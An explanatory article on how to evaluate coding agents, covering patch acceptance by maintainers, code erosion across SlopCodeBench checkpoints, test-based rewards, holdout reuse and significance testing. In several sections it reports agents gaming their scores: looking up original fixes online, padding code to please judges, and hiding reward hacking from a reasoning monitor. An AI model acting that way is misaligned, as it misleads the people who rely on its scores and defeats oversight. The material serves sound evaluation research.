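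The tests' quirks are the hardest explanation to assess. Because the number of faulty tasks is fixed, they can explain a rising score only if agents get better at guessing what those tests require or pass more of the weak ones with wrong patches. Regrading successive models' patches with looser and stricter tests would measure this, but the existing regrading studies used the top agents at one time. The nearest evidence on the trend is a finding by the research organisation METR, reported in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, that maintainers' acceptance of patches rose about 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. METR considers this result statistically weak. Maintainers also reject patches for poor style, so even a firm result would not show how much of the difference came from the tests' quirks.

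## Code that passes its tests and grows harder to change

The verdicts behind METR's trend line also show how much a test score leaves out at any one time. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches from five models without being told who or what had written them. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the patches, and METR included the other 31 to see whether the tests were rejecting good work.

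METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches, even after it adjusts for inconsistent reviewing. When maintainers were shown 47 human patches that their projects had merged years ago, they accepted only 68%, so METR divides the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Its published averages imply that maintainers accepted about 40% of the passing patches, or just under 60% after the adjustment. The sample of 47 is small, so the adjusted figure is uncertain. It would be about 70% if the true acceptance rate for human patches were 55%, and about 50% if that rate were 81%.

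Some rejections concerned style or the project's conventions. Others were for patches that didn't fix the issue or broke other code, which are ordinary errors that the tests missed. The agents had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to comments. METR expects that better prompting could remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is a year old.

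Figures from live projects are in a similar range. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite acceptance rates of 35–64% for 456,000 changes that agents submitted to 61,000 repositories. Maintainers also turn down well-written changes they don't want, so these rates don't measure code quality alone. Gorinova and colleagues work at Tessl, a company that builds tools for coding agents. They argue that hidden tests check local behaviour and can't detect whether a patch duplicates existing code, breaks the project's conventions or tangles its dependencies.

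These faults matter mainly when somebody has to change the code again. SWE-bench doesn't test a second change to the same code, so it can't measure how much harder they make later changes.

### Agents that inherit their own code

Each problem in the benchmark *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a series of three to eight specifications, called checkpoints. The agent writes a program for the first checkpoint and then extends it to meet each of the others. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files for text. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by code structure, and later ones add automatic fixes and three more languages. An agent whose main loop handles only Python files has to restructure the program at the second checkpoint.

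At each checkpoint the agent receives the new specification and its old files, but no record of its earlier conversation and no tests. The specifications describe only the program's external behaviour, so the agent chooses the internal design and has to work with it at later checkpoints.

The paper appeared in March 2026 with 20 problems and 93 checkpoints. A later revision has 36 problems and 196 checkpoints, and the figures below come from it unless stated otherwise. With the standard prompt, GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. Claude Opus 4.6 led the first version with 17.2% but scored 9.7% on the larger set, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. In the first version, no agent completed any problem from start to finish.

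These low rates don't by themselves show that the code is decaying. GPT 5.5 passed the core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows, at 66.8% of checkpoints. It passed all the new tests, including hidden edge cases, at 28.1%. The rate falls to 14.8% when tests from earlier checkpoints are included, and one old bug can make every later checkpoint fail.

### Verbosity and structural erosion

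Orlanski and colleagues therefore measure the code itself. Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = (lines flagged by a rule or copied from elsewhere in the program) / all lines.

The rules (137 in the first version) look for patterns such as a variable used only once. Suppose that in a 200-line program the rules flag 50 lines and a duplicate detector flags 30, with 10 lines in both sets. Together they flag 70 different lines, so verbosity is 70/200 = 0.35.

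Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly one plus the number of decisions in a function, such as `if` statements and loops. Each function has a mass,

mass = complexity × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Here is an invented program with three functions:

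| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read settings | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Print results | 6 | 25 | 30 |
| Find matches | 12 | 36 | 72 |

Only the last function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 72/118 = 0.61. A new feature might need eight more decisions and 28 more lines. If the agent puts them all into "Find matches", that function reaches a complexity of 20 and a mass of 160, and erosion rises to 0.78. If the agent writes a separate function for the feature, erosion falls to 0.43, although both versions could pass the same tests.

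Agents often chose the first option. In the forge problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the last checkpoint, the agent had replaced it with a hand-written loop that handled each of seven options in two nearly identical branches.

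### Comparison with human repositories

Erosion and verbosity each rose in about three-quarters of the agents' runs. The first version reported 80% for erosion and 89.8% for verbosity, so the result is weaker on the larger set of problems, particularly for verbosity.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 maintained Python repositories at up to 30 points in each one's history. The first version included 48 repositories. The rows on change cover only repositories with enough usable history.

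| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Ended more verbose than they began | About three-quarters | 68% |
| Ended more eroded | About three-quarters | 53% |
| Average rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Average rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |

Most human repositories also became more verbose, despite the claim in the first version's abstract that human code "stays flat". The agents' verbosity rose five to six and a half times as much per step. The agents' code also started out more verbose, with a mean of 0.44 compared with a human median of about 0.16.

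A step means something different in each column. For an agent, it is a substantial new feature in a small, young program. For a repository, it is the interval between two sampled commits, which might cover an afternoon or a year, and the codebase may be so large that even a year's work hardly changes the average. Orlanski and colleagues say the repositories are not a matched baseline. A fairer test would give programmers the same sequence of specifications, since human code may also deteriorate quickly in the first weeks of a project.

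High verbosity can also be deliberate. Hugging Face's Transformers library scores 0.451, about the same as the agents, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

### Whether eroded code is harder to extend

If erosion makes code harder to change, a more eroded program should do worse at the next checkpoint or cost more to extend. The revised paper tests both:

| Measure of the current program | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
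|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Duplicated code | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Number of lines | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion predicts almost nothing about whether the agent's next extension will pass its tests, and only a little about its cost. The number of lines of code predicts both better. The agents' code clearly became more eroded, but these results give little reason to think that erosion made later checkpoints difficult for them. It might still slow down human programmers, who can't reread a thousand-line function in seconds, but none worked on the code in this study.

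Early design seems to matter in some of Orlanski and colleagues' examples. In the first version's code-search problem, all seven agent configurations passed every test at the first two checkpoints, although some had built an extensible design and others had hard-coded the first few search types. At the third checkpoint, Opus 4.6 passed 40 of 44 tests, while GPT 5.2 Codex and GPT 5.3 Spark passed about half and failed all six core tests. Structural search may have been too difficult for the weaker models, whatever their starting design. Giving each model another model's code at the second checkpoint would separate the two explanations.

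### A cleaner start and the same decline

Orlanski and colleagues also tried to prevent the decline with an "anti-slop" prompt, which instructed the agent to avoid oversized functions, long chains of `if` statements, trivial wrappers, single-use variables and unnecessary defensive checks. The prompt cut verbosity by about 28–36% and erosion by about 34–58%, depending on the model. It names several of the faults that the two measures count, so part of the improvement may come from the agent avoiding those particular faults rather than from better design in general.

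The effect on correctness was mixed. The share of checkpoints where the code passed all new tests fell from 28.1% to 24.0% for GPT 5.5 and from 26.0% to 23.5% for GPT 5.3 Codex. It rose from 23.5% to 25.5% for GPT 5.4, although that model passed the full set of old and new tests slightly less often. The cleaner code also cost about 25% more per checkpoint to produce for GPT 5.4 and 11% more for GPT 5.5.

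The prompt barely changed how fast the code got worse. The agent received the instructions again at every checkpoint, so forgetting can't explain this. In the first version, the rates of decline with and without the prompt did not differ significantly, but short runs on 20 problems could easily have missed a modest difference.

A lower starting level and a slower decline have different effects over time. Suppose a program starts with a verbosity of 0.40 and gains 0.0144 at each checkpoint, the agents' average. A prompt that cuts the starting level by a third, to 0.27, gives a lead of 0.13, and the program uses that up in nine checkpoints. The benchmark's problems have at most eight, so the prompted code would still be cleaner than the ordinary code's starting point when the problem ended. Over 30 checkpoints, the figures would be:

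| Approach | Start | After 9 checkpoints | After 30 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Cleaner start | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Half the rate of decline | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Real code is unlikely to decline in a straight line for that long. But the cleaner start helps more on a short project, while a team that expects to extend a program for years would gain more from halving the rate of decline. Regular refactoring might halve it, as might a tool that rejects changes that make a function too complex, but Orlanski and colleagues tested neither.

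### Neglect without selection

In SlopCodeBench, the agent never saw the tests or the quality measures, and its latest program became the starting point for the next specification whether it had passed or failed. Because nothing selected for a high score between checkpoints, the decline is not an example of Goodhart's law. The agents did what each specification required and neglected everything else, and the effects of that neglect accumulated from one checkpoint to the next.

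Selection may have played a part earlier, when developers trained the models. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, explains why rewards based on tests would do little to discourage such neglect. A bug usually has several fixes that pass, and a pass-or-fail reward gives a 1 to a fix that only suppresses the symptom as well as to one that removes the cause.

Suppose a model writes a sound repair 10% of the time, a workaround that passes the tests 30% of the time and a failing patch 60% of the time. Under the formula from the discussion of majority voting, each update multiplies the probabilities of both passing fixes by the same factor before rescaling, so workarounds remain three times as common as sound repairs. In the limit, the model writes sound repairs 25% of the time and workarounds 75%. The user benefits from the increase in sound repairs, but every patch now passes,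 so further training on the same tests does not favour sound repairs over workarounds.

The Qwen Team lists this as an open problem but doesn't test it. Nobody has yet compared one model's SlopCodeBench results before and after training on tests, so the link between test-based rewards and the agents' habits remains a plausible guess.

### When training does select on tests

*The Verification Horizon* reports that as the team trained a coding agent on test results, the agent's pass rate could stay high while more and more of its successes relied on shortcuts, such as finding the original fix online. The team then added a monitor that checked the agent's commands and network use and penalised suspicious attempts. During training, a reviewing agent searched for new kinds of shortcut and added them to the monitor's list.

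The table gives averages over SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro. The last row is the sum of the first two.

| | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no flagged behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with flagged behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer choosing by total pass rate would have picked the agent trained without the monitor, although far fewer of its successes were clean. Here, unlike in SlopCodeBench, repeated selection on a score made the score misleading.

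As with the lookups in Jain's audit, the agent might have solved some of the flagged tasks without the shortcut, so the 40.2% probably understates its ability. Likewise, the sharp late fall in clean successes during training without the monitor may reflect lost skill, or the agent may just have begun looking up answers to problems it could already solve. The 60.5% may be too high, since the monitor that defined a clean success also shaped the training, and any shortcut the monitor missed would count as clean.

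### Quality measures as targets

One response to the limits of pass-or-fail rewards is to reward quality directly. Verbosity and erosion are easy to compute, but they are proxies too, and an optimiser could lower either score without improving the code. In the invented program above, splitting "Find matches" at an arbitrary point into two functions with complexities of 6 and 7 would reduce erosion from 0.61 to zero. The logic would be just as tangled, and a reader would have to follow it through two functions instead of one. Verbosity is a share of the program's lines, so adding 80 pointless lines that no rule recognises to the 200-line program would lower it from 0.35 to 0.25.

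A model judge could in principle recognise both tricks, though Wahi's judge gave high marks to tidy code with serious faults. The Qwen Team trained a model to build web pages using judges that looked at screenshots and, in one version, also at the source code. The model learned to write longer and longer styling and script code, which raised its grades.

The team replaced them with a judge that scored each page by using it in a browser, clicking buttons and filling in forms. The length of the code then stayed stable, and scores on test tasks were higher. Padding no longer raised the judge's score, but two pages that behave identically would still deserve the same grade for behaviour, even if one were much harder to change.

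## How to tell degradation from improvement

The Qwen Team tracked code length and test-task scores alongside the grades from its web-page judges, so it could see that the judges were rewarding padding. Every optimised agent needs second measurements like these, and they are much easier to collect if the evaluator plans them before the first round. The steps below are in the order the evaluator has to carry them out. They are written for a developer improving a coding agent over many rounds, but they also apply to a single program that is revised repeatedly.

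### Before the first round

The evaluator first freezes a reference set of tasks the optimiser will never see, along with everything that affects their scores, such as the repository revision, dependencies, tests, time limit and scoring program. Jarmak would also fix the model version, sampling settings and tool permissions. A review of one of Jarmak's experiment designs found that one system would receive a transformed copy of each repository and the other the original. A task-by-task comparison would have been meaningless because the two systems would have been doing different work under the same task names.

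The starting agent's output on these tasks also belongs in the reference set, because later steps compare old and new patches side by side, and nobody can rerun the old agent once the provider has withdrawn its model.

The evaluator also writes down, before the experiment, the smallest gain that would justify shipping a new version. That figure determines how many tasks the set needs, and recording it early stops anyone from deciding that a two-point gain is enough just because the experiment produced one.

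### Scoring every kept version

The developer saves each version the search keeps, and the evaluator scores them all on the visible and hidden tasks. It is best to score the hidden tasks after the last round, because a developer who sees the results earlier will be tempted to act on them. This delays any warning of degradation, so a developer who wants one during the search can split the hidden tasks in two, using one half for monitoring and saving the other until the search ends.

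A score is meaningless if the tests ran on the wrong code or crashed halfway. Jarmak recommends a third verdict, "indeterminate", for cases where nobody can show that the check ran properly on the intended version. Unreliable checks are common enough to matter. Jarmak cites a study of 1,960 Java projects in which developers reran 3.2% of automatic builds, and 68% of the rerun builds changed outcome although the code was the same. Developers rerun the builds they already suspect, so the rate for all builds must be much lower. But a loop that reruns only failures until they pass will turn this noise into a higher score, so an evaluator who repeats checks should repeat passes and failures alike.

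The evaluator compares how much each version's visible and hidden scores have risen since the start. The gap between them is less useful here because it can widen while both scores improve.

Several attempts per task also allow a comparison of pass@1 and pass@k. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. It is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. With 3 successes in 20 attempts, pass@5 is 0.60. The simpler calculation 1 − (1 − 3/20)⁵ gives 0.56 and is too low on average. Both agents need the same sampling settings, because a lower temperature makes output more concentrated without any training.

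### Blind comparison by experts

Hidden tests and model judges can miss the same faults as the score the developer optimised, so the next step is to ask people. For each reference task, a reviewer receives one patch from the old agent and one from the new, in random order and without labels, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Reviewers should first judge the code alone, then read each agent's explanation and choose again. The evaluator can compare the two sets of choices to see how much of the preference comes from polish.

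Reading a patch may not reveal whether it will be hard to maintain. In a more expensive version of the test, programmers add the same new feature to both agents' patched code, without knowing which agent wrote which, and evaluators record how long the work takes.

The sample should include ordinary tasks as well as suspicious ones. Jarmak warns that if people review only the cases where they already disagree with the judge, they miss the errors that the judge shares with another automatic check.

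Such panels need many comparisons to detect an improvement. With 60 pairs and no ties, reviewers must prefer the new agent in at least 39 for the result to reach the usual 5% significance level. If the true preference rate is 60%, a 60-pair panel has about a one-in-four chance of reaching significance, and it would need about 200 pairs for an 80% chance. A few dozen comparisons without a clear winner are therefore weak evidence that nothing improved.

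Finally, the evaluator runs the old and new agents on another benchmark and with another model, as the developers of several self-revising agents did.

### Reading the results

| Result | Reading it supports | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Visible and hidden scores both rise | The agent improved | Both sets share a blind spot, the hidden answers leaked, or the developer picked this version for its hidden score |
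| Only the visible score rises | Overfitting or a shortcut | The hidden set is too small to show a real gain, or too hard to register progress on simpler work |
| The visible score rises and the hidden score falls | The search made the agent worse | Chance, or a fault or time limit that affects only the hidden tasks |
| pass@1 rises and pass@k falls | Concentration, at the cost of rarer solutions | Only one or two tasks changed, or the sampling settings did |
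| The judge's grade rises and blind preference does not | Polish | Too few comparisons, or a benefit reviewers can't see, such as speed under heavy load |
| Gains shrink from round to round | The search has found most of what it can reach | The remaining tasks are harder |

The explanations in the last column need different checks. If only the visible score rises, reading the newly passing patches will often reveal a shortcut, and adding hidden tasks will show whether the hidden set was too small. If both scores rise, planting impossible cases can expose leaked answers. A fall in pass@k matters to a developer who generates many patches and can test them all, but much less to a user who takes the first one.

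In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez (2026) describes how each extra round of revision produced a smaller gain on a public coding benchmark, until the gain was close to zero. By then, the remaining unsolved tasks were fewer and harder, so the slowdown alone doesn't show that the agent had stopped improving.

### Whether the proxy still orders cases correctly

Jarmak proposes a check on the proxy rather than the agent, based on work by Laidlaw and colleagues (2024). In their account, reward hacking has occurred when a proxy stops tracking independently measured quality. The evaluator fixes a sample of tasks and has experts judge the starting agent's patches without seeing their proxy scores. The evaluator then measures how well the proxy's ordering of the patches matches the experts' judgements. After further rounds, the new agent attempts the same tasks, and experts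 judge its patches by the same rules. The evaluator measures the match again and calculates the change, with an uncertainty interval.

Suppose experts find 40 of the first 80 patches acceptable. Pairing each acceptable patch with each unacceptable one gives 1,600 pairs, and the proxy scores the acceptable patch higher in 85% of them. Experts also accept 40 of the new agent's 80 patches, but the proxy now ranks only 70% of the pairs correctly. A standard formula that treats the two sets of patches as independent puts the 95% confidence interval for the fall at about 1 to 29 percentage points. If the figure had fallen only to 75%, the interval would have included zero, so 160 expert judgements are enough to detect only a large deterioration.

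Telling degradation from improvement requires checking the metric on new patches, because an unchanged test suite will always give the old patches the same scores, however inaccurately it scores the new ones. In Wahi's document review, for example, the judge could have kept ranking the early explanations as before while passing every later one that opened with the right vocabulary.

The relationship between the proxy and quality can weaken even when the agent hasn't found a loophole. Jarmak lists other causes, including experts whose standards have drifted, lost records and a workload that no longer resembles the sample. The patches may also have become more alike in quality. In the simple noise model from the first section, where quality and error vary equally, the correlation between proxy and quality is 0.71. If optimisation cuts the variance in quality to a quarter of its original value,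 the correlation drops to 0.45, although the proxy's errors are no larger than before. The evaluator should therefore check the spread of expert ratings before concluding that the proxy has degraded.

Until the cause is clear, Jarmak would stop using the proxy to accept or publish anything. Raising the pass mark could make the problem worse, because a stricter cut-off selects more strongly for whatever the proxy scores too highly.

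The proposal has little practical evidence behind it. Jarmak's own version compares an evaluator's scores with whether merged changes survive for 30 days, and it has never run on live data. It would also give no information about changes that never got merged.

### The statistics of a six-point gain

Suppose a new agent solves six percentage points more of the hidden tasks than the old one. Whether that could be luck depends on how many tasks changed in each direction. If b tasks are newly solved, c are newly failed and there are n in total, then

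gain = (b − c) / n,

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

| | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Newly solved | 11 | 55 |
| Newly failed | 5 | 25 |
| Gain | 6 points | 6 points |
| Standard error | 4.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Gain divided by standard error | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% interval | −1.8 to 13.8 points | 2.5 to 9.5 points |
| Chance of so uneven a split between equally good agents | 21% | about 0.1% |

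The last row comes from McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one agent solved and the other failed. The rest don't help to decide which agent is better.

This calculation requires both agents' results on each task, not just their overall scores. If an evaluator knew only that the old agent solved 50% of the 500 tasks and the new one 56%, they would have to treat the scores as results from unrelated sets of tasks. The standard error would then be 3.2 points instead of 1.8, and the same gain would fall just short of significance. Comparing the agents task by task reduces the error because it removes the variation between easy and hard tasks, which both agents share. The evaluator also needs to count newly solved and newly failed tasks separately, because a six-point gain from 30 newly solved and 24 newly failed tasks out of 100 is only 0.8 standard errors.

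With the turnover in the table, an 80% chance of detecting a true six-point gain takes about 350 tasks, and a three-point gain takes about 1,400. Smaller studies also exaggerate the gains they do detect. If 16 of 100 tasks change between pass and fail, at least 13 of them must be improvements for the gain to be significant at the 5% level. With 13 improvements and 3 losses, the measured gain is ten points, so a true six-point gain reaches significance only when chance raises the measured gain to ten points or more.

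Repeated attempts make smaller score differences detectable when an agent's results vary from run to run. Jarmak cites an example in which collecting more responses to the same questions cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

A search program can use the same reasoning to decide which changes to keep. *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026) describes a loop that edits an agent's harness and keeps a change only if it beats the best earlier score by a margin, called a dead band, that depends on the number of tasks. This filters out many lucky results but not all. With a margin of two standard errors, a worthless change has about a 2% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of 40 independent worthless changes passes is about 60%.

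### Tasks from the same repository

These calculations assume that each task provides independent evidence. Tasks from one repository don't, because they share a build system, a test framework and coding conventions. If the agent learns from a scaffold edit how to run one project's tests, it may solve ten more of that project's issues, but those ten successes are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

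The usual correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of tasks per repository and ρ is the correlation between changes on two tasks from the same repository. Suppose the 500 tasks come from 12 projects of equal size, and ρ is only 0.05. The variance triples, and the gain falls from 3.4 standard errors to 1.9. Spread over 50 projects, the same number of tasks would give 2.8. Adding repositories therefore does more good than adding tasks from the same few, and with only 12 groups even the corrected figure is rough.

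In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) reports that this correction removed one of the study's own results. Kwon compared ways of having AI models review code, using eight files with planted defects and three runs per file. Reviewing each file twice found the defect in 22 of 24 runs, compared with 14 of 24 for a single review. Treating the runs as independent gave a p-value of 0.017.

But runs on the same file mostly agreed. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and method, the three runs either all found the defect or all missed it. Kwon therefore repeated the analysis, counting each file as one observation. The two-pass method had done better on five files and equally well on three. If neither method were better, all five differences would favour the same method one time in 16, so the p-value rose to 0.0625. The p-value for a second comparison rose from 0.019 to 0.109.

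Kwon's groups are repeated runs on one file rather than different tasks from one repository, but in both cases the uncorrected analysis counts the same chance variation several times. The correction doesn't show that a second review is useless, because the study had only eight files. Kwon estimates that detecting most plausible effects would take 12 to 25 files, and more runs on the same eight would not make up for having so few.

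### How a hidden set wears out

A hidden set gives a fair score only while nothing about the agent depends on it. Suppose a developer scores 20 equally good versions on the 100 hidden tasks, and any two versions get different results on 16 of them. The highest scorer will beat the average by about five points through luck alone, nearly as much as the gain in the worked example. If the developer keeps building each round on the top scorer, the hidden set gradually becomes a second visible set, even though the agent never reads the hidden tests.

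Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using data whose attributes could not predict the labels. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction, and by more than one standard error, in both sets. About 500 attributes pass this test by chance. A classifier that took a majority vote over 500 of these attributes scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could have an expected accuracy above 50% on new data.

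The attributes' correlations with the held-out labels average only about 0.015, but all 500 were selected to have the right sign, and together they add 13 points of false accuracy. A developer who keeps dozens of small prompt edits because each one slightly raised the hidden score is doing much the same thing.

Optimisation also degrades monitors that look for cheating. Jarmak describes experiments by Baker and colleagues in which a model checked a coding agent's reasoning for signs of reward hacking. This worked well until training strongly pressured the agent to avoid detection. The agent then kept exploiting the tests, but its reasoning looked harmless. Retrying until the monitor flags nothing has a similar effect, even without training.

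### A holdout built for reuse

Dwork and colleagues also proposed a way to use a held-out set repeatedly, called Thresholdout. Applied to an agent, it would work as follows:

1. The developer submits a version, and a program calculates its average scores on the visible and hidden tasks.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, the developer receives only the visible score.
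3. If they differ by more, the developer receives the hidden score with noise added, and the program deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

An answer that only repeats the visible score reveals almost nothing about the hidden tasks, and the noise limits what the other answers reveal. In the simulation with random labels, the method prevented the false accuracy of 63%. The accuracy it reported could still be off by up to four points, the threshold Dwork and colleagues set.

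The mathematical guarantee is that the number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided few of the submitted versions overfit. But it requires far more tasks than coding benchmarks have. With the theorem's constants, answering 100 questions to within ten points with 95% confidence and a budget of one requires about 1.4 million held-out tasks. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend those constants for direct use, and their simulation used less cautious settings, but it still had 10,000 examples.

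The guarantee assumes independent examples, but coding tasks from the same repository are not independent. The threshold also makes sense only if an honest agent would score about the same on both sets. SpecBench's hidden tests are deliberately harder than its visible ones, so an honest but limited agent could use up the budget immediately. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) adds that the method quickly becomes unusable when many of the submitted ideas are bad, as they may well be in an automatic search. For a few hundred tasks, it is more practical to look at hidden scores rarely and replace the tasks after they have influenced a few decisions.

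### The ImageNet replication

However, held-out sets may last longer than this theory suggests. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that researchers had been competing on for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures to build new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, then tested existing models on them.

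Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models ranked in almost the same order. On ImageNet, AlexNet, an early model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and one of the best models fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Recht and colleagues divide a drop in accuracy on a new test set into three parts: sampling error, adaptation to the old test set, and a difference in difficulty between the old and new images. Sampling error is only about one point for 10,000 images. Later models lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones. If adaptation were the main cause, they should have lost more, since researchers had tuned them against the old set for longer. Each point gained on the old ImageNet set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and each point on CIFAR-10 to 1.7. Recht and colleagues could also recover almost the original scores by keeping only the easiest new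 images.

The CIFAR-10 figure is partly an effect of high scores. The best model had only 1.6 points left to gain on the old set, so progress there had to look small. That explanation doesn't apply to ImageNet, where the best models still misclassified about one image in six. On these benchmarks, models scored lower on fresh data mostly because the data was harder, and years of competition had still selected better models.

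Coding agents can search the web for a task's solution or edit the program that marks their work, which the image classifiers couldn't do. Developers of self-revising agents also give their optimisers detailed records of each failed task, which contain far more information than a single accuracy figure. Rankings of coding agents seem less stable too. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra changed places between the repaired SWE-bench Pro and Pigott's new tasks, although those two sets differ much more than the old and new ImageNet test sets do.

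Direct evidence on overfitting by coding agents is mixed. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tested optimisers on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in two phases, with new tasks in the second. One optimiser, GEPA, made strong gains on the first tasks, but its changes helped little on the new ones or even reduced performance. By contrast, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reports that scaffolds evolved on Polyglot also improved results on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual and worked with other models.

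How much access agents have to the validation data may explain some of the difference. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) studied agents that do machine-learning research and found that their successful strategies were usually simple, which left little room for memorising a test set. When the agents could see individual validation examples and were told to maximise the score, they found strategies that stopped working without that access.

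### When pleasing the metric is the right thing to do

An agent that raises its score by doing what users want has improved, even if the score is the only reason for the change. Suppose a search adds a rule that the agent must run a project's own tests before it submits a patch. The rule spreads because it raises the benchmark score, but it also helps users.

A benchmark by Jarmak once scored agents on how much of the relevant code they retrieved, without penalising anything irrelevant, so an agent could earn a perfect score by returning the entire repository. Jarmak withdrew the measure after a day and switched to one that also penalises irrelevant material.

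The difference between these cases is whether users would want the change if nobody were scoring the agent. The agent's motive doesn't separate them, since a search would keep both changes purely because they score well. An evaluator can often check whether users would want a change by removing it and repeating the blind comparison. Without the rule about running tests, more patches would break and reviewers would notice. Without the stock preamble in Wahi's compliance explanations, the judge's grade would probably fall, but an expert who cared about the defects would have no reason to change their mind.

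A metric can also use people's behaviour directly. *CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) scores AI code reviewers by whether developers act on their suggestions, using more than 500,000 GitHub pull requests. A tool that raises this score by getting developers to fix more real problems has improved in the way its users would want.

There are still ways to raise it without reviewing better. Zhang and colleagues name five:

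- deploying a tool mainly in favourable repositories
- writing for the model that decides whether a suggestion matches a later change
- flooding reviews with low-effort suggestions
- creating repositories that lower competitors' scores
- exploiting known measurement periods

They limit how much any one author or repository can contribute, and exclude pull requests where nobody responded to the review. More than half of the merged pull requests had no human activity after the tool's comments, which could mean that the advice was poor or that nobody read it.

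As a test of whether the score reflects quality, experts judged 150 comments without seeing what the developers had done. Across 11 tools, the experts' ratings correlated at 0.69 with the share of suggestions that developers acted on. This is encouraging, but the sample was only about 14 comments per tool. Most of the research team works for Martian, which runs the benchmark, and two members work for companies whose tools the benchmark ranks.

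Even this measure can miss what users want. A tool could stop looking for serious bugs and make only small, safe suggestions. Developers would accept each suggestion at once, but they wouldn't want such a reviewer. Zhang and colleagues also calculate how many of the problems that developers fixed had been pointed out by the tool, but a bug that both the tool and the developers missed doesn't affect either figure. Experts won't find such a bug by rating only the tool's comments. They would have to review the code themselves and compare their findings with the tool's.
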